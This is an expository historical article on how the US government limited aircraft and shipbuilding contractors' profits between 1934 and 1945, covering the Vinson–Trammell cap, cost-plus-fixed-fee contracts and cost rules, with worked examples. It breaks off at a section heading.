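# Profit limits and contract renegotiation in state-directed aircraft manufacturing

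## Why the government had to set aircraft makers' pay

Between 1934 and 1945, the United States government decided a growing share of what American aircraft companies built, but the companies remained privately owned. Because the government was also their main customer, it had to decide how much they could earn. It used four main methods: a legal cap on profit, contracts that repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee, fixed prices that both sides could revise later, and the recovery of excessive profits afterward. Congress introduced the last method, called renegotiation, in 1942. The government also taxed excess profits from 1940.

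The government had to set aircraft makers' profits because buyers of warplanes had very little ability to compare offers or go elsewhere. In most trades buyers can do both, so nobody needs to set a seller's profit.

### A product without a market price

The Army and the Navy were the only large American buyers of combat aircraft, and before 1939 they bought few. American factories built fewer than 4,000 planes in 1938, including civilian ones, and largely by hand, according to the chapter *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Foreign orders weakened the government's bargaining position for a while. By September 1940 Britain, which had taken over France's orders, planned to buy more than 14,000 American planes, and some manufacturers with all the British orders they could fill showed little interest in U.S. government contracts. But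 the Air Corps, the Army's air arm, still decided which models a company could export, so the foreign orders strengthened the makers' position without creating an open market.

Competition was also limited because the company that had designed a plane held the drawings and the experience of building it, so no rival could offer the same plane for less. In the 1920s, a House committee under Representative Lampert of Wisconsin urged the government to recognize design rights and to buy aircraft and engines without competitive bids, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Report Lampert Aircraft Committee* (1926). But negotiated buying remained politically dangerous. In about 1935, Time magazine reported that a House subcommittee was demanding the dismissal of the Air Corps chief, Major General Benjamin Foulois, mainly because he had bought planes by negotiation.

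Nobody knew what a new type of aircraft would cost until a factory had built some, and a change in the specification could invalidate what the factory had learned. In 1940 the manufacturers told the government that rising wages and material prices, along with the move to mass production, made an accurate estimate impossible.

Competitive bidding could not keep prices down in wartime. James Withrow, a New York lawyer, explained in *The Control of War Profits in the United States and Canada* (1942) that sealed bids bring the lowest price only when industry can produce more than the government wants. When the government wants more than industry can produce, bidders have no reason to undercut one another. In *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War*, Hensel and McClung, both Navy procurement lawyers, considered the cost of production the only standard available for wartime prices.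 The aircraft purchasing law in the U.S. Code (1925) already protected the government's right to audit a contractor's books for the exact cost of a job, and offenders faced up to five years in prison.

A sole buyer could not dictate the price either, as the Navy had learned when buying armor plate. In 1897, when the Navy was paying $574 to $671 a ton, Congress set a limit of $300, and the manufacturers refused to make armor at that price. They accepted contracts after Congress raised the limit to $400 during the war with Spain, but refused again when it cut the limit back to $300 in 1899. The following year, Congress let the Secretary of the Navy pay whatever he judged reasonable.

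### Directed work and seizure

In directed work, the government decides the kind, quantity or priority of the work, while the company remains privately owned and managed. Aircraft production from 1940 closely fits this description. The President called for 50,000 planes a year, and the services chose the models. According to the official history, the government paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting the factories. Private companies still ran the plants, even those the government owned.

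A compulsory order is stronger than an ordinary contract but weaker than seizure. The company must by law accept the order at a fair and just price, but its managers stay in charge. In a seizure, the government takes possession of the plant and is responsible for running it. Seizure is less effective when the product is hard to make, because the government needs the engineers and foremen as well as the buildings and machines, and they may not work as well under new management.

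### Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts

A fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so the company keeps any saving and bears any overrun. A cost-plus contract repays the company's allowable costs, which are those the government's rules accept, and adds a profit. The profit may be a percentage of the cost or a dollar fee agreed beforehand. Some contracts also add a bonus for keeping costs below an estimate.

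Suppose both sides expect a plane to cost $50,000. The company's profit then depends on the contract and on the real cost as follows:

| Contract | Plane costs $40,000 | Plane costs $50,000 | Plane costs $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $55,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | loss of $5,000 |
| Cost plus 10 percent of cost | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
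| Cost, $5,000 fee and half of any saving | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Under a percentage contract, the company earns more by spending more. A fixed fee removes that incentive but gives the company no reason to cut costs. A fixed price gives it the strongest reason to cut costs but is also the riskiest for both sides, because a wrong estimate can ruin the company or give it a windfall.

Officials recognized most of this early. In July 1917 a conference of purchasing officers and accountants recommended fixed prices wherever the parties could agree on fair terms. The Interdepartmental Conference's *Uniform Contracts and Cost Accounting Definitions and Methods* (1917) allowed cost-plus contracts for novel products and for work with changing plans. Its examples included aircraft and aircraft engines.

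### Profit on price, on cost and on capital

Suppose a company with $10 million of its owners' capital spends $92 million in a year making planes and sells them for $100 million. Its $8 million profit is 8 percent of the price, 8.7 percent of the cost and 80 percent of the capital. The first two percentages express the same limit, and Congress wrote both into the profit cap of June 1940.

Aircraft companies could show such a gap between profit on price and profit on capital because they were small firms filling very large orders, often with public money. The government was already advancing them money in the First World War. The *Abstract of Aircraft Investigation* (1919) lists a $4 million advance to the Curtiss company. The pattern was different in heavy industry. According to figures cited in a 1942 U.S. Supreme Court opinion, the largest American steel company's 1917 profit was 58 percent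 of sales, but its earnings were 25 percent of investment. The two numbers come from different compilations, so the comparison is rough.

The plane maker in the example earns less than that steel company as a share of price but more as a share of capital, so each can be expected to want Congress to use the measure that makes its own profit look smaller. There are also real reasons to disagree about the measure. Capital is what the owners stand to lose, so a return of 80 percent on it looks excessive, especially when the government has financed the work. Yet much of what an aircraft company contributes is design skill and organization, which hardly appear in its capital. Capital is also hard to measure. Hensel and McClung describe a Virginia shipbuilder whose 1917 taxes took fourteen years to settle because nobody could establish how much capital it had invested.

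Tax also complicated the comparison, because government officials generally measured profit before tax, while most businessmen, Withrow reported, counted only what remained after tax as profit.

Even good sources confuse profit as a percentage of cost with profit as a percentage of price. The official air history gives the 1939 cap on aircraft profits as 12 percent of cost, while Hensel and McClung give it as 12 percent of the contract price, which allows a profit of 13.6 percent of cost.

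### What the First World War taught

In the first months of that war, the Army and Navy kept advertising for bids, and their purchasing agents drove up prices by competing for the same supplies. As wages and material costs rose, companies refused to quote fixed prices. The Army and Navy then made most of their large purchases under percentage-of-cost contracts.

Aircraft orders were very large for such a young industry. Congress voted $640 million for the program in July 1917, according to the National Archives' *Penguins Don't Fly*, but the program had produced little by the time the money ran out. The Dayton Wright Airplane Company was in its sixth month when it received a cost-plus contract for 4,000 bombers, according to the aviation history site From Balloons to Drones. It also took a separate fixed-price order for 400 training planes.

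The Interdepartmental Conference had warned that a percentage fee would tempt contractors to inflate their own costs and those of their subcontractors. Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, investigated the aircraft program for the Attorney General and reported in October 1918. Hughes (1918), in *Report of the aircraft inquiry*, wrote that such contracts led to waste and abuse and imposed "an almost intolerable burden of cost accounting", which itself slowed production. The accounting complaint also applies to fixed-fee contracts, since an auditor must check every cost under either form. According to *Probe Reveals No Graft*, a newspaper account of the time, Hughes mainly blamed the program's failure on defective organization and a lack of competent direction.

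The services wrote a profit limit of 10 percent of cost into many cost-plus contracts, but Hensel and McClung found no sign that anyone tried to recover profits above the limit. The government relied instead on taxes, which the Treasury estimated absorbed about 70 percent of the wartime increase in profits. A Senate committee later put the share at 44 percent.

### Bethlehem Steel and the padded estimate

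The bonus for savings was meant to provide the incentive that the fixed fee lacked, but a long dispute over merchant ships exposed a flaw in the bonus.

During 1917 and 1918 the Emergency Fleet Corporation, the government's shipbuilding agency, negotiated thirteen contracts with Bethlehem Shipbuilding, part of the largest shipbuilding company in the world. The agency wanted lump-sum prices, but Bethlehem refused. Its vice-president, Joseph Powell, proposed that the agency pay the cost of each ship, a fixed fee, and half of any saving below an agreed estimate. For one class of tanker the fee was $185,000 and the estimate $1,865,000. As long as the actual cost stayed below the estimate, every extra $100,000 in the estimate brought Bethlehem another $50,000.

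According to the U.S. Supreme Court record, the company's estimator began with a similar tanker that the company had recently finished. He assumed that materials would cost more than twice as much, that wages would rise 29 percent and that efficiency would fall by about 30 percent. He added 10 percent for contingencies and extra equipment, for a total of $1,863,000. Powell then added $10 a ton, partly for expensive steel and partly because, as he testified, "I knew I would not get what I asked for". The government's negotiators, who had no cost figures of their own, complained that the price was too high until Powell came down to within $2,000 of the estimator's total. The negotiation therefore removed Powell's margin but left all the estimator's allowances in place.

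Across the thirteen contracts, the estimates totaled $119.75 million, and the ships cost about $93 million before extra work. With extras, the cost was about $109 million, and Bethlehem claimed profits of about $24 million, or 22 percent. It is not certain that Bethlehem padded its estimates on purpose. The lower courts found no fraud, and the appeals court called the estimates honest. The Fleet Corporation's general manager had favored generous estimates because he feared that a contractor with a tight estimate would lose interest in saving money. The ships also cost the government less than comparable ships from other yards. Still, the formula paid the company as much for a high estimate as for efficient work, and the court-appointed master who heard the evidence found nothing in the record to explain such a large gap between estimated and actual costs.

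The government sued to recover the excess, and Bethlehem sued for its unpaid bonuses. On February 16, 1942, the Supreme Court upheld the contracts in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel*. The government had argued that it signed under duress, because it needed the ships and only Bethlehem could build enough of them. Justice Hugo Black answered that Congress had given the Fleet Corporation the power to seize the shipyards or impose a price, and that the agency had chosen to bargain. Bethlehem's 22 percent profit was not unusual for World War I. Salmon canneries had averaged profits of 52 percent of cost in 1917.

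Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, thought the power of seizure was useless in bargaining. Bethlehem had nearly conceded this when it admitted that what the government needed from it was "its knowledge of how to build ships". Black replied that nobody had raised seizure with the company, so the Court could not assume that its staff would have refused to serve. The record could not settle that disagreement. Frankfurter also argued that profit as a percentage of cost, here 22 percent, was a poor measure for a company that had risked nothing and worked with money the government advanced.

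Black conceded that such profits might "justly arouse indignation" but held that judges could not rewrite contracts that Congress had authorized. If the country needed stronger protection against war profits, Congress would have to provide it. Ten weeks later Congress passed the first renegotiation law.

### The measures in order, 1934 to 1945

Hensel and McClung supply most of the dates up to 1942.

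- **March 27, 1934:** Congress capped profit on Navy contracts at 10 percent of the contract price in the Vinson–Trammell Act.
- **April 3, 1939:** Congress extended the cap to Army aircraft and set the limit for all military planes at 12 percent of price.
- **June 28, 1940:** Congress lowered the limit to 8 percent of price or 8.7 percent of cost, whichever was less. Aircraft makers refused to sign contracts on those terms.
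- **July 1940:** Congress authorized the Air Corps to negotiate contracts without competitive bids.
- **September 1940:** Congress gave the President power to place compulsory orders with manufacturers.
- **October 8, 1940:** Congress adopted an excess-profits tax and suspended the profit cap for companies subject to it.
- **December 27, 1941:** The President limited the fee on cost-plus contracts under his new war powers to 7 percent of estimated cost, where no other statutory limit applied.
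- **April 28, 1942:** Congress ordered the renegotiation of war contracts.
- **October 21, 1942:** Congress set the excess-profits tax at 90 percent, with a tenth of the tax refundable after the war.
- **February 25, 1944:** Congress rewrote the renegotiation law, which in the end covered profits earned up to December 31, 1945.

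## The Vinson–Trammell cap on aircraft profits

Between the world wars Congress considered about 200 bills and resolutions on war profits, according to Hensel and McClung, but passed no general law on the subject. The cap on aircraft profits came out of a shipbuilding bill. Early in 1934 the Navy asked for money to build up to the strength that the naval treaties allowed, which reopened the argument about what munitions makers had earned in the First World War. Congress authorized the ships and aircraft and limited their makers' profits in the same act.

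### What a contractor had to sign

Section 3 of the Vinson–Trammell Act barred the Navy from ordering a ship, an aircraft or any part of one unless the contractor accepted certain conditions. The Treasury set them out in a statement printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942), a record of hearings on war profits. The contractor promised to:

- report its price, cost and profit under oath when it finished the work;
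- pay the Treasury any profit above 10 percent of the contract price;
- open its factory and books to auditors from the Navy, the Treasury or a committee of Congress;
- avoid splitting an order to escape the limit;
- give no subcontract to a company that refused the same conditions.

The conditions applied to contracts and subcontracts above $10,000. If a company did not pay what it owed, the Treasury could collect the money the same way it collected unpaid income tax. Treasury regulations, last revised in August 1940 as Treasury Decision 5000, determined which expenses counted as costs.

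Suppose a company built naval aircraft for $850,000 under a $1 million contract. It could keep $100,000 of its $150,000 profit, and the other $50,000 was excess. The company also owed income tax on that $50,000, so the Treasury subtracted the tax from the excess profit the company had to repay, to avoid collecting the same money twice.

The cap was harder to enforce on subcontracts. Under the 1940 regulations, a contractor that failed to bind a subcontractor to the cap became liable for the subcontractor's excess profit. But companies disputed who was a subcontractor. The Aluminum Company of America argued that some of its sales fell outside the act, and the Board of Tax Appeals largely agreed in August 1942, four to six years after the disputed profits were earned.

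### How Congress changed the cap, 1936 to 1940

At first the Treasury assessed each contract separately. A company that made 15 percent on one contract and lost money on another still had to hand over the excess on the first. In June 1936 Congress let companies pool all the contracts they completed in a tax year and deduct a net loss from the next year's excess profit. The text of the law and the Treasury's account both show that the amendment allowed pooling, although Senator David Walsh, who chaired the 1942 hearings, wrote that it forbade pooling.

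Under the 1936 rules, a company that earned 2 percent one year and 18 percent the next owed the full excess for the second year, with no credit for the low profit in the first. In April 1939 Congress raised the limit for aircraft to 12 percent of price and let aircraft companies carry forward both losses and shortfalls below 12 percent for four years. The limit for shipbuilders stayed at 10 percent, and they could carry forward only losses, for one year. Congress also brought Army aircraft under the cap for the first time, so companies that built for both the Army and the Navy faced a single rule.

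After the fall of France, Congress expected very large orders and tightened the limit. For contracts signed after June 28, 1940, companies could keep profits of up to 8 percent of price or 8.7 percent of cost, whichever was less. To spare small suppliers, Congress also raised the threshold to $25,000 during the emergency. Contractors complained that they could not predict costs or get parts on time, and on September 9 Congress restored the 12 percent limit for new aircraft contracts.

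A month later Congress suspended the cap for companies subject to the new excess-profits tax. The suspension covered contracts signed in any tax year that began after December 31, 1939, and older contracts still unfinished by then. As a result, no company ever owed anything under the 8 percent limit.

### One company under the 1939 rules

This example uses an invented company that builds only military aircraft, and it assumes that Congress left the 1939 rules in place for three years. The company completes one contract in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. In the second year, a $1.5 million contract earns $300,000 and a $500,000 contract loses $30,000.

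| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total contract price | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Total cost | $950,000 | $1,730,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Profit | $50,000 | $270,000 | $500,000 |
| Allowed profit (12 percent of price) | $120,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Profit compared with the allowance | $70,000 below | $30,000 above | $140,000 above |
| Earlier shortfall used | none | $30,000 | $40,000 |
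| Excess profit | none | none | $100,000 |
| Shortfall left to carry forward | $70,000 | $40,000 | none |

If the company's income tax on the $100,000 of excess profit is $20,000, it pays the Treasury the remaining $80,000.

Under the original 1934 rules, the same contracts would have produced $350,000 of excess profit before the tax credit. Pooling the two contracts of the second year, as Congress allowed from 1936, cuts that to $270,000. Raising the limit from 10 to 12 percent removes another $100,000, and the carry-forward removes the last $70,000.

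The order of the years also mattered, because companies could carry a shortfall forward but not back. If the three years had come in reverse order, the company would have had $170,000 of excess profit and a $70,000 shortfall that it could use only if it earned more than 12 percent in a later year.

### What the Treasury collected

By August 31, 1942, the Treasury had assessed about $7.45 million on naval ships and aircraft, which it did not separate, and $70,068 on Army aircraft.

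Companies had reported about $6 million of the naval total themselves. The Treasury added about $1.6 million in further excess profit, interest and penalties, and canceled about $132,000 that it had assessed by mistake. It still had to settle 1,021 of the 3,982 naval reports and 24 of the 51 Army reports.

Hensel and McClung judged the cap a failure even in peacetime, partly because it had yielded so little. The low yield is weak evidence of failure. An official of the Bureau of Internal Revenue told the Senate Finance Committee that only very small Army contracts had been finished before the cap was suspended. The suspension also came before the Navy's shipbuilders had completed some of their larger vessels and before much of the expansion in aircraft production.

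The yield would also be low if few companies earned more than the limit. The House Naval Affairs Committee sent questionnaires to 5,198 Navy contractors about their business from 1940 to November 1941, and Time's *U.S. At War* reported the results when 2,300 had replied. The average profit was 7.99 percent, apparently of cost, since the reported totals come to 7.4 percent of price. The average on naval aviation contracts was only 4.59 percent, and almost 31 percent of those contracts lost money, because the Navy had made expensive changes to the specifications.

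Some contracts were far more profitable than these averages, including one that earned 247 percent, though Time suggested it might have been a small one. Hensel and McClung cited a January 1942 report by the same committee as evidence that the cap had not prevented very large profits. But by then Congress had lifted the cap from most contracts of the period, so the profits on them are weak evidence of how well it worked.

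### Whether the cap rewarded high costs

Robert Eichholz, a Treasury tax lawyer, made this charge against flat profit limits in general at the 1942 hearings, when senators were considering such a limit as a substitute for renegotiation. He compared two companies making the same item. One spends $1,000 and earns 4 percent, while the other spends $800 and earns 10 percent. The second company earns the higher rate, but the government pays it $880 and pays the first $1,040. An 8 percent limit would take money only from the cheaper supplier.

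Eichholz also argued that a flat limit works like a 100 percent tax on profit above it. A company that has reached the limit gains nothing by saving labor or materials. It may even gain by buying things it can use later and charging them to the government. Senator Walsh asked why government inspectors could not refuse such charges. Eichholz answered that there were probably too few auditors to check so many contracts thoroughly, and that an auditor could not give a company the incentive to find a cheaper method.

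How far this criticism applies to the aircraft cap depends on the company's profit and the version of the cap. Under the 1939 rules, a company with a fixed-price contract and a profit well below 12 percent kept whatever it saved, at least at first. The carry-forward weakened the incentive to save for a company that expected more profitable years ahead. If the invented company had saved another $20,000 in its first year, its shortfall would have been $20,000 smaller and its excess profit in the third year $20,000 larger.

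The June 1940 version gave a worse incentive. Once a company earns more than about 8 percent of price, the limit based on cost is the lower one, so its allowed profit falls as it cuts its costs. In one of the Treasury's examples, a company completes contracts priced at $240,000 at a cost of $200,000. It may keep $17,400 in profit, before credits from earlier years. If it had wasted another $20,000 on the same work, it could have kept $19,140, or $1,740 more before tax.

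A company could also benefit from a high estimate before it signed. Under the 12 percent limit, every $100,000 added to the agreed price raised the company's allowed profit by $12,000.

The War and Navy Departments also objected, in the *Joint Statement by the War, Navy and Treasury Departments* (1943), that a single percentage was unfair to companies that contributed different things. One company might spend years and its own money developing a product, while another made it in a government-supplied plant using the first company's methods. Under a flat limit, both could earn the same rate. If a newcomer's costs were twice as high because it lacked skill, it might receive twice the profit. The departments concluded that even a separate rate for each industry would rarely be fair.

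The departments were defending renegotiation, which they ran themselves. They argued from general kinds of companies, without measurements, and named no company that had raised its costs because of a profit cap. Still, the arithmetic of the June 1940 limit supports their argument. Congress had also recognized the danger of padded costs earlier. When it put a 10 percent profit limit on merchant shipbuilders in 1936, it refused to count any part of a salary above $25,000 a year as a cost, but it wrote no such rule into section 3.

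### Whether the cap delayed aircraft in 1940

In June 1940 Congress provided about $400 million for Army planes, engines and accessories. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a joint hearing of the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee that August that, almost seven weeks after Congress provided the money, the Army had signed contracts for only 33 of more than 4,000 planes (*Excess Profits Taxation, 1940*, 1940).

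Stimson mainly blamed uncertainty about tax. Companies had to build factories that might stand idle after the emergency, and they did not know how quickly they could deduct the cost from their taxable income or what new taxes Congress would impose. The cut in the profit limit came at almost the same time as the money for the planes, and Stimson said the cut made businessmen unwilling to sign contracts.

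Lewis Compton, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, had more direct evidence against the cap. Six subcontractors had refused to work on a $10 million order for naval guns under the 8 percent limit. An aircraft company had bid on another contract while the limit was 12 percent, but Congress cut it to 8 percent before the Navy awarded the contract. The company's subcontractors then refused the work. Compton added that small firms were reluctant to bid for Navy work because they could not afford the lawyers and accountants needed to comply with the rules.

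Yet when a senator suggested that contractors cared mainly about how fast they could write off new plants, Compton agreed. The Navy wanted one engine maker to double its output to 1,400 engines a month, which would require about $18 million of new plant. The company did not want to spend the money until it knew the write-off rate.

Both refusals that Compton cites concern the 8 percent limit, and the aircraft company had been willing to bid at 12 percent. The evidence is therefore much stronger against the sudden cut of June 1940 than against the earlier cap. The effect of the suspension is also hard to isolate, because Congress settled the write-off, the new tax and the cap in the same law. The House subcommittee that recommended the suspension cited equal treatment rather than delay. It wanted the new tax to treat all defense suppliers alike, whereas the cap applied only to makers of ships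 and aircraft.

In 1939 Canada imposed a 100 percent tax on profits above 5 percent of the capital employed on certain defense contracts. According to a congressional staff study in the Senate Finance Committee record, the government dropped this limit because manufacturers would not accept contracts on those terms.

### The case for a fixed limit

In 1942, Representative Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, still wanted a profit limit written into law. He objected that renegotiation gave department heads arbitrary power over profits and left companies uncertain about what they would earn. A fixed percentage avoids much of that uncertainty because a company can estimate what it owes from its own accounts. Two companies with the same prices, costs and credits owe the same amount, so officials have less room to favor one company or punish another.

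The Navy supported limiting profits even while it asked Congress to repeal this cap. Compton told the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee that repeal without a replacement would leave the field "wide open". In his experience, contractors accepted profit limits as sound policy but needed to know the terms in advance.

By 1942, however, Vinson himself had moved away from a flat percentage of price. In a bill that his committee considered that April, a company's allowance had three parts:

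- 8 percent a year on the cost of the work, counted from the day the company incurred each cost to the end of the contract;
- $6,000 a year;
- 10 percent a year on the first $1 million of its own plant and equipment used for the work, and 6 percent on the rest.

Under this formula, a company that spent $1 million evenly over a year could keep about $46,000 if it worked entirely in a government plant. If it used $500,000 of its own plant, bought without borrowing, it could keep about $96,000. The formula met part of the departments' objection, since companies that risked their own capital would earn more. But slower work would also bring a larger allowance, so Vinson's draft counted no more time than the government estimated the job would need. The committee never sent the bill to the full House, and Vinson blamed other disputed provisions in it.

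### Revival and replacement

Congress had suspended the cap in 1940 without repealing it. In 1979 Congress abolished the Renegotiation Board, the peacetime body that recovered excessive profits, and the old limits took effect again. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, described the consequences in *Suspension of the Vinson-Trammell Act* (1980). Because the threshold was again only $10,000, the cap covered almost every level of supplier to an aircraft or ship. Many were small firms that had never faced a profit limit, and some sold ordinary commercial products. GAO supported a bill to postpone the cap until October 1981.

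GAO called the act outdated, inequitable and unworkable, but did not want to abandon profit limits. Some people thought that newer procurement laws, including the Truth in Negotiations Act and the Cost Accounting Standards Act, had made a limit unnecessary. GAO (1981) replied that these laws had improved contracting but could not control the profits of a supplier that faced no price competition and set out to exploit its position. GAO had little recent evidence that defense profits were too high. Its last study, in 1971, had found that companies earned significantly less on defense work than on comparable commercial work.

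In *Profit Limitation Legislation* (June 1981), GAO argued that the country needed, at a minimum, a profit limit that would take effect in a national emergency. It also favored some limit during any rapid expansion of defense spending. If Congress preferred to amend the old act, GAO suggested extending it to all defense goods but applying it only to contracts won without competition and to their immediate subcontractors. The threshold would rise to at least $5 million, and auditors would check a sample of the reports.

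GAO also wanted to measure profit against the money a company had invested instead of against price or cost. That would remove the direct reward for a higher price or a higher cost. But officials would have to establish how much each company had invested, which had caused long disputes after the First World War.

Congress replaced the act in the defense authorization law of December 1981, which repealed the fixed percentages and gave the President power to issue rules against excessive profits on defense contracts during a war or a declared national emergency.

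## Cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contracts

The Treasury applied the profit cap after a company had finished its work, whereas in a cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contract the two sides agree on the profit in advance. Congress approved this form for naval aircraft on June 28, 1940, in the same law that cut the profit cap to 8 percent. The form suited work that nobody could price, because the company did not have to promise a fixed price.

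### The percentage ban and the fee ceilings

In April 1939, Congress gave the Navy its first authority to use cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contracts, for construction at outlying bases. The Navy Department Library credits these contracts with saving much time because builders could start before the plans were complete. U.S. Congress' *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy*, approved on June 14, 1940, limited the fee on later contracts of this kind to 6 percent of estimated cost.

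The law covering naval ships and aircraft followed two weeks later. Its amended text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* (1958), forbids the Navy to negotiate contracts that pay a percentage of cost. The Navy could pay a fixed fee of up to 7 percent of the estimated cost when its Secretary thought it necessary. The same ceiling applied to the Army's fixed-fee contracts. On July 2, 1940, the U.S. Congress (1940) gave the War Department its own power to buy without advertising for bids. That law also banned percentage contracts and allowed fixed fees, but it set no separate ceiling.

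The 7 percent ceiling applies to the estimated cost, which both sides know when they sign, rather than the actual cost. This distinguishes it from the percentage contract that Congress had just banned.

*Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts* (Roser, 1984), a thesis by an Air Force lawyer, traces how officials and judges applied the ban on such contracts. Whatever a contract was called, GAO came to look for a rate agreed in advance and applied to actual costs, so that the company's pay was uncertain at signing and rose as it spent more. For example, the Agency for International Development once paid aircraft maintenance companies in Burma a "fixed" monthly fee that rose in steps with their costs. A company with $9,000 of costs in a month received a $750 fee, and one with $11,000 received $1,250. The agency called these several different fixed fees, but GAO held that the arrangement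 broke the ban.

Companies could also get around the ban on percentage fees through subcontracts, because the purchasing agencies had not applied the ban to them until 1942. A company on a fixed fee could pay a supplier its costs plus a percentage, then pass the supplier's inflated bill to the government as a cost. In March 1942 the Comptroller General, the head of the General Accounting Office, ruled against a percentage subcontract of about $150,000 under a War Department fixed-fee contract. He reasoned that companies could otherwise evade the ban on any work they subcontracted.

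The ban did not stop anyone from profiting from a high figure agreed in advance. In *Muschany v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court considered a land agent who bought sites for a munitions plant on a 5 percent commission, and so earned more when the land cost more. The majority found that this did not violate the ban, because the government knew the full price of each parcel before it accepted. Similarly, an aircraft company negotiating a fixed fee could not increase its fee by padding costs after signing, but a higher cost estimate before signing raised the maximum fee it could legally request.

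### One contract from estimate to settlement

Suppose the Army orders 400 bombers of a new type in 1941. The company and the Army's negotiators estimate that each bomber will cost $250,000, or $100 million in all, and agree on a fee of $5 million, which is less than the $7 million the law would have allowed. The contract also states a maximum total cost, here the same $100 million.

The company needs money before it has delivered anything. Until mid-1942, the act of July 2, 1940, allowed the War Department to advance up to 30 percent of the contract price, on whatever security it required. If the price is the estimate plus the fee, the limit for this contract is $31.5 million. The advance counts toward what the Army will owe.

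The War Department's *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-A-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1946) describes the monthly reimbursement routine, applying principles the department had approved in May 1942. The company first pays its workers and suppliers, then claims the money back. A direct cost, such as riveters' wages, counts as spent once the company has paid cash or mailed a check. If a check has not cleared after 90 days, the auditor deducts it.

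Overhead takes longer to settle, because a factory's heating, foremen and storerooms may serve several contracts at once. The Army therefore makes provisional payments, somewhat below the estimated overhead, and corrects them later. If the company has $4 million of direct costs in a month and an estimated $1.5 million of overhead, the Army might repay the $4 million and pay $1.35 million toward the overhead. Holding back the remaining $150,000 protects the government against a wrong estimate, but the company has to cover that amount itself until the accounts are settled. The department therefore warned its auditors not to hold back too much.

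The auditor checks whether the contract allows each cost and whether the company incurred it. For direct costs, he also checks whether the company has paid. He first reviews the company's own controls over invoices and payrolls, then checks only some of the transactions, and more of them where those controls are weak. He has to do some of this work on the factory floor during production, because nobody can go back a year later to see whether a machine stood idle or a worker on the payroll was present.

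The company signs a certificate that each claim is correct and just, and a false certificate carries heavy legal penalties. The company may claim a doubtful cost, but must do so separately and disclose the facts, so a dispute over one claim need not delay the others.

GAO normally wants the top copy of a typewritten invoice, and a company that can supply only a carbon copy has to explain why in writing. GAO also wants the original payroll if the company keeps a separate one for the contract, and copies of most purchase orders, except those under $5,000 placed without a bid.

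The Army may change the order partway through. If it adds 40 bombers at the same estimated cost, the estimate rises by $10 million, and the two sides can negotiate a larger fee for the extra work. If higher wages add $10 million to the cost of the original 400, the fee does not change. In *Puget Sound Bridge & Dredging Co. v. United States*, a dispute over a Navy ship, the court rejected a claim for a larger fee where the contract had not changed. It held that the companies were trying to turn a fixed fee into a percentage of cost.

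As spending approaches $100 million, the auditor must keep the Army's payments within the stated maximum and warn the contracting officer of the coming overrun. The officer can then seek an amendment to raise the maximum. This gives the government a chance to reconsider, though it may have little choice with half-built bombers in the factory.

Suppose the Army raises the maximum, and the company finishes the 400 bombers after spending $130 million. The auditors review the final overhead claim and reject $2 million. The government pays $128 million in costs and the $5 million fee. Since the company has spent $130 million, it keeps $3 million before tax.

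### What counted as a cost

How much of its fee a company kept depended on how its contract defined cost. The Army and Navy first took their definition from the profit cap's rules on costs, Treasury Decision 5000, which many of their contracts used to determine what the government would repay.

Fixed-fee contracts gave the rules on allowable expenses a second purpose. Under the profit cap, a refused expense increased a company's calculated profit, which mattered only if it pushed the profit above the limit. Under a fixed-fee contract, the company lost the full amount of any expense the auditors refused.

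In April 1942 the War and Navy Departments published a fuller guide, *Explanation of Principles for Determination of Costs Under Government Contracts*. It did not replace Treasury Decision 5000 in contracts that already used that decision. The guide defined total cost as all company spending "incident to and necessary for the performance of the contract". An expense could be tax-deductible and still not qualify. The guide's lists were deliberately incomplete, so a company could not assume that the government would pay for an item just because it was not prohibited.

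| Expense | Normally accepted | Refused or open to question |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Reasonable pay for managers and staff | Total pay above $25,000 a year, large raises since June 1940, bonuses based on profits |
| Legal fees | Ordinary professional advice | Patent infringement and antitrust cases, reorganizations, claims against the government |
| Advertising | Some notices that support trade or technical journals | Ordinary commercial advertising |
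| Selling | Engineers who adapt a product to the buyer's needs | Salesmen who persuade the buyer, commissions for winning the contract |
| Research | A reasonable share of a continuing program | No general bar |
| Spoiled work | The ordinary run of mistakes | Extraordinary losses from negligence |
| Finance | No general allowance | Interest, income tax and excess-profits tax |

The $25,000 figure was a warning, not a limit. An auditor could question a president's salary of $40,000, but he could also accept it.

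The services refused to reimburse most advertising because companies did not need it to sell bombers to the government. They might allow notices in technical journals, since a company might place one mainly to keep a useful journal in business. Whether legal expenses counted as a cost also depended on their purpose. A lawyer's advice on running the company could count, but the company had to pay the lawyer itself if he sued the government on its behalf.

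Under the rule on interest, companies that had to borrow while they waited for repayment paid the interest out of their fees. A company that borrowed $10 million for two months at 4 percent a year would pay about $67,000. The War Department wanted its auditors to repay costs promptly, in part so that companies would need fewer advances.

The rules let a company with a continuing research program charge a reasonable share of the program's cost to its government contracts, even though the research was for future products and did not help build the current aircraft. The company could not charge depreciation on a plant that the government had provided through the Defense Plant Corporation, the federal agency that financed war factories.

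Dividing shared costs left more room for argument. Suppose a department spends $3 million on overhead, and a fixed-fee contract uses 60 percent of its labor hours but only 40 percent of its machine hours. The contract's share is $1.8 million if the overhead is divided by labor hours and $1.2 million if it is divided by machine hours. The services accepted either method if it suited the work, and preferred machine hours where equipment was expensive and labor was a small part of the cost.

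A company with both fixed-price and fixed-fee contracts in the same department would gain by charging more of its overhead to the fixed-fee contract. If it moved $600,000 of overhead there, the government would repay that amount, even though the factory had spent nothing more. The War Department told its auditors to examine how a company divided its overhead even when only a small share of the plant's work was on a fixed fee.

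### Who pays for a $30 million overrun

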